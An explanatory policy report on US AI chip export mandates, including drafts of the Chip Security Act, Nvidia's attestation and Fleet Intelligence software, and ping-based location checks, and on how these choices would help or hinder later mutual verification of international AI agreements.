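# How the first national AI chip mandates make later mutual verification easier or harder

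## What a chip mandate does and what mutual verification would need

AI chips are processors built to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these export controls. Diversion occurs when an exported chip ends up in a place or with a user that its export authorization does not allow.

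A chip mandate is a legal or contractual rule that AI chips carry, or be covered by, a means of checking them after sale. American lawmakers and officials increasingly want this ability, and the immediate purpose is to catch smugglers. The same chips could later be used for mutual verification, in which rival states each get trustworthy evidence of whether the other is complying with an agreement. The agreement might cap the size of training runs or forbid the wide release of a powerful model before certain tests. Whether chips bought under today's rules could support such an agreement depends on decisions that officials will make with smuggling in mind.

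### Why exported chips are hard to follow

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, and the designers often do not sell directly to the final user. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Chips can be diverted at each of these sales. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, an American manufacturer, to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. One of the accused co-founded Super Micro, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*.

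BIS has few inspectors overseas. Axios (2025) reported that it had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025. By July 2026 the bureau had 25 enforcement officials abroad and was asking Congress for money to raise that to 65. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, its head, Kessler (2026), told a House committee that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, and its overseas officers carried out about 88 percent of them. If BIS had about 12 such officers throughout that year, each made roughly 135 checks on average. The checks covered every kind of controlled good, not only chips.

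An inspector who does arrive may check the wrong machines. In testimony to the House science committee, Allen cited a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news outlet. It found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

The number of chips that get through has to be estimated. Tavenner puts it at over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The research group Epoch AI reached a similar estimate and published its method. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Because newer chips are more powerful than older ones, Epoch AI also converts the total into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. The median is then 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That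 median would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. On the export side, its researchers collected indictments and press investigations, discounted them for possibly false allegations, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of gray-market sellers by the volume each might sell. The two estimates have medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and their ranges overlap considerably.

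The estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for unnoticed smuggling, which is its least certain part. One hundred known diverted chips would imply a total of 125 if investigators catch 80 percent of diversion, but 1,000 if they catch 10 percent. Epoch AI allows for that whole range and centers on 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Super Micro indictment and a reported gap between what the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported and what Nvidia found in Megaspeed's data centers account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

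Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Large-scale diversion is therefore well established, though its exact size is uncertain. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* also treats the volume as unknown.

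### How a chip gives evidence about itself

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it is running. Only that chip should be able to produce the statement, whereas anyone can print a copy of a label and fool an inspector. Some Nvidia chips already support attestation, mainly so that cloud customers can check a machine before sending it confidential data.

The procedure depends on a device key, a secret number inside the chip that proves which chip sent a response. A matching public key lets others check the chip's signatures without learning the secret. A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the sequence for the company's Hopper generation, which is simplified below.

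1. Challenge: the checking party picks a fresh random number, the nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. Measurement: the chip reports measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of the software it is running. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
3. Signature: the chip signs the measurements together with the nonce, using the device key.
4. Comparison: the checking party confirms that the signature is genuine and that the chip's certificate traces back to the manufacturer. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the list of approved measurements.
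5. Verdict: the checking party issues a result that others can act on.

The chip passes only if its signature over the nonce and the measurements is valid under its public key, the nonce is the number the verifier just sent, and the measurements are on the approved list. The nonce stops a cheat from recording a good answer and replaying it later.

The verifier is the party or server that does the checking. An internet standard, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, separates the verifier from the "relying party", which must decide how to act on the result. For example, a bank that refuses to deal with a suspect computer is a relying party. BIS might be a relying party under an export mandate. Under an agreement between rivals, each government would be one, and each would have to ask whose verifier it was relying on.

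NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the verdict's fields, which cover whether the measurements match the reference values and which versions of the driver and the chip's firmware are in use. A pass therefore establishes that a genuine chip is running approved software, but not where the chip is, who is using it or what it is computing. A rule about any of those needs an additional check, such as timing the signed reply.

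Firmware is low-level, updatable software that runs on the chip itself. Above it is the driver, through which the server's operating system controls the chip. A host agent is ordinary software on the server that queries its chips and reports on them. In Nvidia's arrangement, the request for evidence goes through software on the server, so a dishonest operator can withhold or delay a reply but cannot forge one without the device key.

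The root of trust is the part of the chip, fixed in silicon, on which all its later security claims depend. When the chip starts, the root checks the first piece of firmware before letting it run. That firmware can then check the next piece, and so on. If the root is flawed, a chip running altered firmware can report the fingerprints of approved firmware, and no verifier further up the chain will notice. A stolen device key does similar damage because the thief can use any computer to answer challenges meant for the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies extraction of that key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location.

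### Checking a buyer and checking a rival

An export mandate is unilateral. One state writes the rule, its own companies design the chips, and it can punish violators with fines, prosecution or a refusal to license further sales. Nobody has to persuade buyers that the checking is fair, and buyers who dislike the terms can decline to buy.

The checks also don't have to be very strong. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argues that a mechanism that can be evaded can still be worth having if it makes evasion more costly. CSET similarly expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' expenses. False alarms are tolerable because BIS can send someone to look before it penalizes anybody. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location verification, fits this pattern. According to the CAIS Action Fund, a group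 that argues for the bill, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This arrangement may reassure customers who fear American surveillance, but it gives foreign governments nothing to examine.

Mutual verification is a harder problem. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheat is a well-resourced state, and they ask how the US and Chinese governments could each verify that the other is following an agreement. An undetected violation would do more harm than an undetected shipment, because the side that keeps the agreement may fall behind the side that breaks it.

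The rivals would also distrust the same chip for different reasons. Suppose both governments must rely on attestations from American-designed chips, some in Virginia and some in Guizhou. Beijing, which did not build the root of trust, would worry that the designer had left a hidden way to falsify reports or interfere with the chips in China. Washington would worry that a Chinese state laboratory, with physical access to the chips and plenty of time, could extract a device key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any verification that relies on features built into chips.

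A national mandate also covers fewer chips than mutual verification would need to. A rule on exports does not cover the chips in American data centers, which a rival would care about most, and an American rule does not cover chips that China designs for itself. According to Baker and colleagues, states must confirm both that declared uses of large-scale computing are what they are said to be and that no large undeclared use exists. Even a perfect record of where exported American chips are would answer only part of the second question.

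Avellar nonetheless sees export enforcement as a chance to try out mechanisms that could support broader AI agreements. This seems right about the engineering, since running a system across many thousands of chips would show how often compliant chips fail a check and how much the system costs. It would show much less about how well the system would resist a state, because smugglers are weaker opponents than states.

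Parties to an agreement can also verify it by means other than the chip. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including power sensors, devices that tap the network between chips, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart add that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. An agreement would therefore still be possible after a badly designed mandate, but the mandate would remove one source of evidence or make it hard to recover. The parties would then have to rely on methods that may require far more access to each other's facilities.

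### Four tests for a mandate

The differences between checking a buyer and checking a rival can be put as four questions about any proposed design:

- Can the other side check the evidence itself? (the checking test)
- Does the design protect secrets? (the secrecy test)
- Can one side alter it alone? (the control test)
- Can the parties extend it to new rules? (the extension test)

Nvidia's existing attestation service suits its present customers but does badly on the checking test for mutual verification. Nvidia offers software that lets a customer compare a chip's measurements with reference values locally, and any competent government could repeat the calculation. But Nvidia signs the reference values, and the chip's certificate also traces back to Nvidia. A rival could confirm that a chip runs the software Nvidia approved, but not that the software deserves approval. To establish that,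 it would need to examine the firmware and have some reason to believe that the silicon matches its published design.

NVIDIA tells users that its attestation service collects IP addresses and information that uniquely identifies each chip. A commercial customer may accept this, but the same records, gathered over months, could reveal where a government's data centers are. An agreement about AI would make secrecy a greater concern, because the evidence might include information about models, training data and code, which Baker and colleagues say any workable scheme must protect.

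The control test concerns who can change the system after both sides have accepted it. Nvidia keeps the reference values outside its customers' systems, which is sensible because a customer's machines may be compromised. Under a treaty, however, that arrangement would let a company subject to one party's laws decide which software counts as trustworthy. Firmware updates and any feature that can shut off a chip raise the same problem. For verification tools that double as enforcement tools, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action. The same requirement could also apply to updates and reference values.

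The rules have already begun to extend beyond location. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips, which covers customers who use chips in a third country's data center over the internet (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The chip may be exactly where its license requires, so a system that reports only position gives no evidence of a breach. An agreement on training runs would go further and require measuring how much computation the chips had done.

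Some of the tests conflict. More detailed evidence is easier for a rival to check, but it also reveals more about the party providing it. A system that nobody can alter easily passes the control test but cannot be extended. Requiring joint approval for changes eases this second conflict, though it also lets each party veto repairs, including urgent ones.

### What it means to foreclose or preserve

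No first mandate is likely to pass all four tests, and none has to. The prospects for a later agreement depend on how much it would cost to correct the mandate's mistakes. A choice preserves mutual verification if the parties could reverse it at a bearable cost once they wanted an agreement, and forecloses it to the extent that reversal would mean replacing hardware already in use.

Some parts of a chip mandate are easier to change than others. An operator can change a server's policy in weeks, including who may query it, how long it keeps records, and which verdicts it issues. Reversing a hardware choice takes years. A root of trust that only one company can vouch for stays in every chip that carries it, and a better design helps only the chips made afterward. Each year of sales adds to the stock that someone must replace or work around. Baker and colleagues warn that chips with inadequate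 security may need replacing.

Retrofitting can lessen this problem. Scher and Thiergart think that one version of a FlexHEG, a secure processor and tamper-resistant enclosure placed around an AI chip, could be designed and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips. Nobody had built the device when they made this forecast, and fitting it to a large installed stock would take additional work.

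Quick reversal also has a drawback, because if an American operator can open a verifier server to Chinese inspectors in a few weeks, it can shut them out again just as quickly. A server policy preserves the option of an agreement with little sacrifice, but the two sides would have to make the policy harder to change before a rival relied on it.

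## What the US proposals require and leave open

The main American proposal for a chip mandate is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress have rewritten several times since May 2025. The original version called for chips that could verify their own location. Later drafts would also let the Commerce Department accept methods that don't change the chip, such as visits by auditors or a company's certification that it can account for every chip it holds.

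By early December 2026 the bill was close to passage. Its supporters had attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and Scott's was the last approval needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The combined bill was due to appear within days, and its final wording may differ from every earlier draft.

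### How the requirement changed

The *Chip Security Act* (S. 1705), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on May 8, 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require covered chips to have location verification mechanisms. A chip without one could not be exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. License holders would also have had to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was with the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

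A week later Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, with seven cosponsors from both parties. It was nearly identical to the Senate version, except that it gave the Secretary of Defense no role in the later studies of chip security.

A draft replacement dated July 15, 2025, doubled the deadline to one year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". The new wording made room for methods unrelated to the chip's design, such as audits, which might help secure a chip but can't be built into it. The draft's examples of mechanisms that would count included audits and company certifications. In August 2025 Huizenga drafted an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) to add the Act to the previous year's defense bill, but that attempt did not make the Act law.

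On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further revision by 42–0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment, which Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) credited with giving the effort new urgency. The revision's main requirement, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), is that the mechanism show "whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". The mechanism would no longer have to establish a chip's location as such.

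The two requirements can give different results. Suppose Commerce licenses a chip for a data center in Malaysia and the buyer moves it to Thailand without permission. A location check should expose the move, but a mechanism designed only to detect diversion to destinations of concern might miss it if Thailand is not one of them. Checking only for diversion lets operators reveal less about their facilities, but it would be of little use under an agreement with China, because the parties would expect to find many chips there and would want to know which declared site each one was in.

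Huizenga prepared another version on June 28, 2026, as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the House's new defense bill. The table compares it with the May 2025 bills and the July 2025 draft.

| Provision | May 2025 bills | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Commerce must require | Chips outfitted with location verification | Chips secured by mechanisms that verify location | Chips secured by a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion to a destination of concern |
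| Types of mechanism | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism | The same, with audits, certifications, pings and other methods as examples | The same, with more kinds of company allowed to certify |
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Commerce shall require them | Commerce shall require them | Commerce may require them |
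| Assessment of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then annually for three years |
| If Commerce finds a further mechanism appropriate | It shall require it within two years | It shall require it within two years | It may require it within two years |
| Kill switches | No limit; Commerce must study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | The Act does not direct Commerce to require them | The Act does not direct Commerce to require them |
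| Hardware mandates | No limit | The Act does not direct Commerce to mandate hardware-based location verification | The Act does not direct Commerce to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware |

The committee's text of March 2026 already had the one-year deadline and the focus on diversion, but in the wording Rehman quotes, it would require Commerce to secure reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment would require this only as far as Commerce's own recommendations to Congress supported it. Commerce would in effect set its own standard, so a cautious report at 210 days would produce a weak rule at the one-year deadline.

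### Four ways to comply

The July 2025 draft describes the permitted routes most fully:

- **Site audits.** Auditors periodically visit the end user's approved destination, or take an inventory of the chips there.
- **Company certifications.** A company with its headquarters in the United States, or one of its subsidiaries, periodically certifies that it can account for all its chips. Commerce must first be satisfied that the company keeps them under continuous and sufficiently secure control.
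- **Ping-based location verification.** A "trusted" landmark server, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Secure software or firmware handles the exchange.
- **Other methods.** Commerce may accept anything else that it finds can establish a chip's location with "significant confidence".

The June 2026 amendment would open certification to any entity that Commerce considers reliable, including foreign ones. It would also expand the control that a company must certify to cover repair and disposal, when a chip could leave even a well-run data center without being stolen. For example, an operator might send a faulty server to an outside workshop.

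Rehman points out that a single method is enough and that Commerce decides which. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which estimates what the committee's version would cost the government, likewise treats audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible methods rather than a combined requirement.

Commerce could satisfy the same statute with audits, certification or pings, and the resulting mandates could have very little in common. If a cloud company in Malaysia had 10,000 covered chips, an audit rule might have inspectors count them only twice a year. Under a certification rule, a manager might sign a form if the company were an American subsidiary. A ping rule would require each chip to respond to a server, perhaps every day.

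Pings, audits and certification would also each leave something different for a later agreement to build on. Pings would put device keys to regular use and require a network of landmark servers, which rival governments might later adapt if they could agree on who ran it. Audits would produce trained inspectors and make admitting them somewhat more routine, which would help wherever the technology fell short. Certification would contribute least, because Beijing has little reason to accept the word of a company that answers to American law, and Washington would be just as wary of a Chinese company's.

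Rehman objects that the "periodic" audits in Congress's drafts need not be random or unannounced, so an operator who knows the date can move equipment beforehand. An operator could also show inspectors fake equipment. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a prosecution in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. Asking each machine for a signed reply would make this kind of deception much harder, and nothing in the drafts prevents Commerce from combining signed replies with audits.

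The drafts also leave Commerce to settle most of the practical details:

- how often auditors come, how much notice they give and who employs them;
- which companies count as reliable enough to certify their own chips;
- who runs the landmark servers, and whose trust makes a server "trusted";
- how often a chip must answer, and how precise the result must be.

The most important of these questions for mutual verification is who has to trust the server. In an export rule, "trusted" presumably means trusted by the Commerce Department. A server in Singapore owned by an American chip designer could easily qualify, but a Chinese inspector would have no reason to believe its timings.

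The June 2026 amendment adds that requirements may vary by region and party, according to the risk of diversion. Commerce could accept certification in Japan but require pings for identical chips in Malaysia. This makes sense for an agency with limited staff, but parties to a mutual verification agreement would need comparable evidence from every site, and many chips would never have responded to a ping. Commerce could reduce this problem by ensuring that every chip can respond to pings, even where it does not yet require them.

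The government does not appear to plan to do much of the checking itself. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more employees under the bill, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would finish the regulations, process license applications, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The estimate includes no worldwide audit program or server network. The office therefore seems to assume that chip designers, data center operators or their contractors will gather the evidence. Commerce would have the power to demand information from them, and could choose to keep a record of each chip's location and user.

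### Deadlines and later enhancements

Suppose that the president signed the June 2026 text into law on December 31, 2026. Commerce would then have the following timetable:

1. **December 31, 2026:** begin assessing possible mechanisms, in consultation with other departments and the public.
2. **July 29, 2027:** tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose.
3. **September 27, 2027:** publish a proposed rule.
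4. **December 31, 2027:** issue the final rule.
5. **December 31, 2028:** finish a first assessment of enhancements, meaning improvements to the mechanisms already required. Three annual assessments follow.
6. **December 31, 2030:** reach the last date for requiring enhancements from the first assessment, if Commerce took all the time it had.

Had the May 2025 bills been signed on the same day, they would have brought in the first requirement by June 29, 2027, and any additions by the end of 2029. Rehman thinks the longer periods are far too slow for a technology that changes this fast, and suspects that they resulted from industry pressure. But they are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

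Delay has mixed effects on later verification. It lets more chips go abroad without the required system, but a department with only 180 days would probably have adopted whatever a manufacturer could already supply. A year gives it time to consult security specialists and to ask whether anyone besides the manufacturer could check the results.

A phrase kept from the original bill limits that advantage. The first requirement must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so a better method that appeared during the year of rulemaking might have to wait for the assessment of enhancements. The phrase protects companies from a rule that depends on technology nobody has built, but it also favors systems that are already on sale.

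Commerce's duty to act on the assessment has also changed. Under S. 1705, if the department judged an additional mechanism appropriate, it had to require that mechanism within two years. The July 2025 draft kept this duty and also directed officials to develop incentives, such as faster licensing for chips with better security. The June 2026 amendment changed "shall" to "may", so Commerce could find an enhancement appropriate and still not require it.

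The newer wording changes little in practice. Commerce always had discretion over whether to call a mechanism appropriate, so a reluctant department could have avoided the duty by declining to do so. Under the newer wording, it can openly report to Congress that a mechanism works and explain why it is not yet mandatory. That report might itself help negotiators of a later agreement, since it would have to cover feasibility, cost and how easily someone could tamper with the mechanism. It would give them an American estimate of what it takes to defeat each method, although the most sensitive parts could be in a classified annex.

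Congress has also narrowed the purposes for which Commerce may look for enhancements. The May 2025 bills asked it to consider mechanisms that would serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" it thought appropriate, which would easily have included checking a rival's compliance with an AI agreement. The June 2026 amendment instead lists compliance with export law, detection of diversion, identification of smuggling intermediaries, American technology leadership and smooth implementation. It also no longer names workload verification as a subject to study.

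An official who wanted to add a chip feature to prepare for mutual verification would therefore have to show that it also helped against smuggling. Some features would meet that test, including stronger protection for device keys. A feature that let a foreign government check the evidence for itself would be harder to defend, because American export enforcement doesn't need it. Congress could restore the broader purpose with one line in the statute, without requiring Commerce to do anything.

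### Kill switches, hardware and chips at home

The later drafts end with rules of construction, instructions for how officials and courts should read the law. The June 2026 amendment provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality. Its two examples are kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The July 2025 draft did not include the word "meaningfully", so the newer wording allows a small increase in vulnerability.

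These rules prevent Commerce from using this Act to require a kill switch, but they do not prohibit kill switches. Another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement authority under export law, and a chip designer could still add a kill switch voluntarily. The rules are probably enough to reassure an American company worried about a costly new requirement. They offer less reassurance to a Chinese operator worried about a remote shutdown, because they limit what the Act can require, not what the chip can contain. A ban on kill switches, together with some means of inspecting the firmware, would give a rival more reason to trust the chip.

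The hardware exclusion has become more precise. The July 2025 draft ruled out mandating "hardware-based" location verification. Read broadly, that wording might have cast doubt on requiring a ping signed with a key stored in the chip. The June 2026 amendment excludes only location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware, so Commerce could require new firmware that uses keys and security processors already in the chip.

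The limit also applies only to location verification. If Commerce later decided that chips needed tamper-resistant enclosures, this clause would not obviously prevent it from requiring them, provided that the enclosures did not reduce performance. Drafters who want to keep that option would need to resist a broader exclusion covering all hardware. They need not ask for a hardware mandate now, because a rushed one could lock a poor root of trust into millions of chips.

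The June 2026 amendment also confines the Act to chips abroad, so the Act does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to covered products in the United States. This limit is natural for an export law, and it spares American data centers the expense of compliance. But if a rival later asked for evidence from American sites, their operators would have no practice providing it or protecting their secrets while doing so.

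Commerce could also suspend the whole arrangement. The amendment would let it waive any requirement if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and had not been made unnecessary by other export powers. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Such waivers are ordinary in export rules, but in an agreement between rivals this one would fail the control test, since one government could stop the evidence from being supplied. The parties would need a separate commitment that overrode the waiver.

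### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". When lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, they said the necessary technology existed, but Nvidia had not publicly confirmed this.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, has since given a different account of the company's view. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia representatives discussed the technical questions with Foster. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to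 confirm the account.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral, but it is believable because Nvidia's recent chips can already do most of what timing a signed reply requires. The association may have been addressing a different question. Running such checks reliably across many countries is much harder than getting a chip to answer a server, and stopping a skilled operator from cheating is harder still. Foster's account supports the claim that a chip can answer a server, but leaves open whether the other two are feasible.

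The objection is also weaker against the recent drafts than against the original May 2025 draft, which would have required location verification for every covered chip within 180 days. Under the later drafts, if pings proved unworkable, Commerce could turn to audits or certifications, which companies in many industries already use. The association's warning is therefore a better reason for Commerce not to choose pings too quickly than for Congress to do nothing.

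Supporters have answered the industry mainly by pointing to the scale of smuggling and to the changes they have made. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga says the bill would scale up existing security practices and that it drew on technical help from the administration and feedback from industry. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, adds that the bill carries out a recommendation for location verification in President Trump's AI Action Plan. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors a hard line on China, urged committee members to vote for the bill on national security grounds.

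According to the findings in S. 1705, better detection of smuggling could also benefit exporters by allowing more flexible controls and larger shipments to more countries. This prospect is a real incentive for chip companies, but the bill would only require Commerce to recommend possible relaxations to Congress.

Nobody has published an official estimate of what the mechanisms would cost industry. The Congressional Budget Office found that the private-sector mandate in the committee's version would cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year, but this covers only the duty of companies without licenses to supply information on request. The office did not count the mechanisms themselves, the largest component of the bill's cost, because advanced chips already need an export license, and under federal budget law an extra condition on a license is not a mandate.

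### The route through Congress

The bill's prospects improved in the summer of 2026. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, said that the Senate's main package of changes to the defense bill would include the Chip Security Act. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, welcomed the package on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, but much of the technology industry opposed all three bills.

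By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, and negotiators then had to produce a single bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the House and Senate texts. On the day Scott gave approval, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the three measures, argued there that any chip leaving the country should carry a tag showing where it goes, Faisal reported. Her proposal is closer to the May 2025 bill than to its successors, under which a chip might carry no tag.

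The bills grouped with the Act may affect how China responds to it. Beijing denounced all three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese officials will encounter location checks as part of a law that also cuts off China's supply of chips and equipment. If Washington later proposed the same checks as a neutral tool for an agreement, it would have to overcome that history, and a technically sound design would only partly help.

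### Nvidia's own mandate

In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software that data center operators could choose to install. On November 30, 2026, when the bill's inclusion in the defense package was nearly settled, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to adopt the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Faisal reported that Fleet Intelligence can track processors for US government audits.

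Requiring customers to agree to install the software gives Nvidia a reason to ask where a chip is if it never reports. While installation was voluntary, the operator might simply have preferred not to take part. The requirement does not cover smugglers who buy through a front company and sign nothing, and it applies only to one manufacturer's chips and one class of customer. Even so, neoclouds abroad are an obvious place to start, since the disputed chips in the Megaspeed case belonged to one.

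Nvidia's announcement also weakens the argument that tracking is infeasible, because the company would be unlikely to impose Fleet Intelligence on its customers if it expected the software not to work. The announcement does not show how well the software resists an operator who wants to deceive it, which remains uncertain.

The requirement could shape the federal rule before Commerce writes it. Under the June 2026 timetable, officials would have about nine months to publish a proposal and would have to rely on techniques that were feasible when the law took effect. By then, many operators might already be running Fleet Intelligence. Commerce could accept it as one of the "other" mechanisms, or accept a certification based on its reports. Operators that had paid to install it would have reason to ask for this, and vendors of competing systems would have to prove them against one already in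 use.

This may work well for export enforcement, because Commerce would get a working system sooner and at little public expense. But mutual verification would be harder if the rule named Nvidia's product or copied its features, because one company would then decide what the evidence contained and how it might change. Other chip designers would have to imitate its approach. The choice is still easy to undo, since it rests on contracts and software. Commerce could keep it that way by specifying what the evidence must establish, publishing the format chips use to report it, and accepting any tool that meets the standard.

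## Choosing how location is established

Officials can find out where a chip is by sending someone to look, asking its owner, reading satellite signals or timing a signed reply from the chip. The Commerce Department may soon have to choose among such methods, and only some of them produce evidence that a rival government could reproduce independently.

### How a timed reply limits distance

Ping-based location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds, a signal can therefore travel at most 200*t* km. The chip can be no farther away than half of that:

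distance in km ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a landmark server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 ms after sending its challenge, the chip must be within 400 km, and no part of China is that close to Singapore. If a slow router or a busy processor took up 2 of the 4 ms, the signal traveled for only 2 ms and the chip is actually within 200 km. But the server's operator can't tell how much of the 4 ms was delay, so the bound stays at 400 km.

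Added delay can only make a chip look farther away. To hide a chip's move from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, an operator would need its replies to arrive sooner than the 26 ms that a round trip through fiber takes, which no software can achieve. Proxies and virtual private networks make the move harder to hide because they lengthen the route.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence. A fast reply places a machine near the server, but a slow one can't show that the machine is outside a forbidden region, since its host may have added the delay.

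The 200 km figure assumes fiber, but a state might use a faster medium such as radio, which travels through air at almost 300 km per millisecond. A verifier worried about private radio links would have to allow 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time, so the chip in the 4 ms example could be up to 600 km away.

Some systems use tighter distance estimates based on ordinary internet traffic, which rarely takes a straight route, but these estimates are easier to fool. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns about dark fiber, spare cable that an operator can use privately. Signals in it avoid congestion and detours, so a chip could seem nearer than it is.

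A later design document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out a working procedure, simplified here:

1. Operators place landmark servers at known locations, often by renting them from cloud companies, and calibrate them by having them ping one another.
2. The chip's owner adjusts the firewall so that the chip and the servers can communicate.
3. A server sends a challenge. The host machine's central processor (CPU) passes it to the AI chip, which signs a reply with its device key, and the CPU sends the reply back.
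4. The server repeats the measurement about 20 times and keeps the shortest time, which contains the least unexplained delay.
5. Several servers convert their shortest times into circles on a map. The chip should lie where the circles overlap.
6. The system repeats the whole check over hours or days and flags the chip only if suspicious readings persist.

Research cited in the document achieved an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmark servers, and similar accuracy in the United States with 450. IAPS gives a wider range for timing methods, about 10 km to 1,000 km.

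How precisely timing can locate a chip depends largely on having a server nearby. Alpay and Alpay located a rented Nvidia B200 using 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices. They discarded one probe because its reading was physically impossible for its registered position. The others placed the machine within 44 km of the data center its provider had named and ruled out all 11 false sites. The nearest probe recorded a delay of 0.79 ms, which meant the machine was at most 79 km from it. In another test, on a machine said to be in Sofia, the tightest circle from measurements to 30 public servers was 3,168 km, and timing alone could not rule out Reykjavik.

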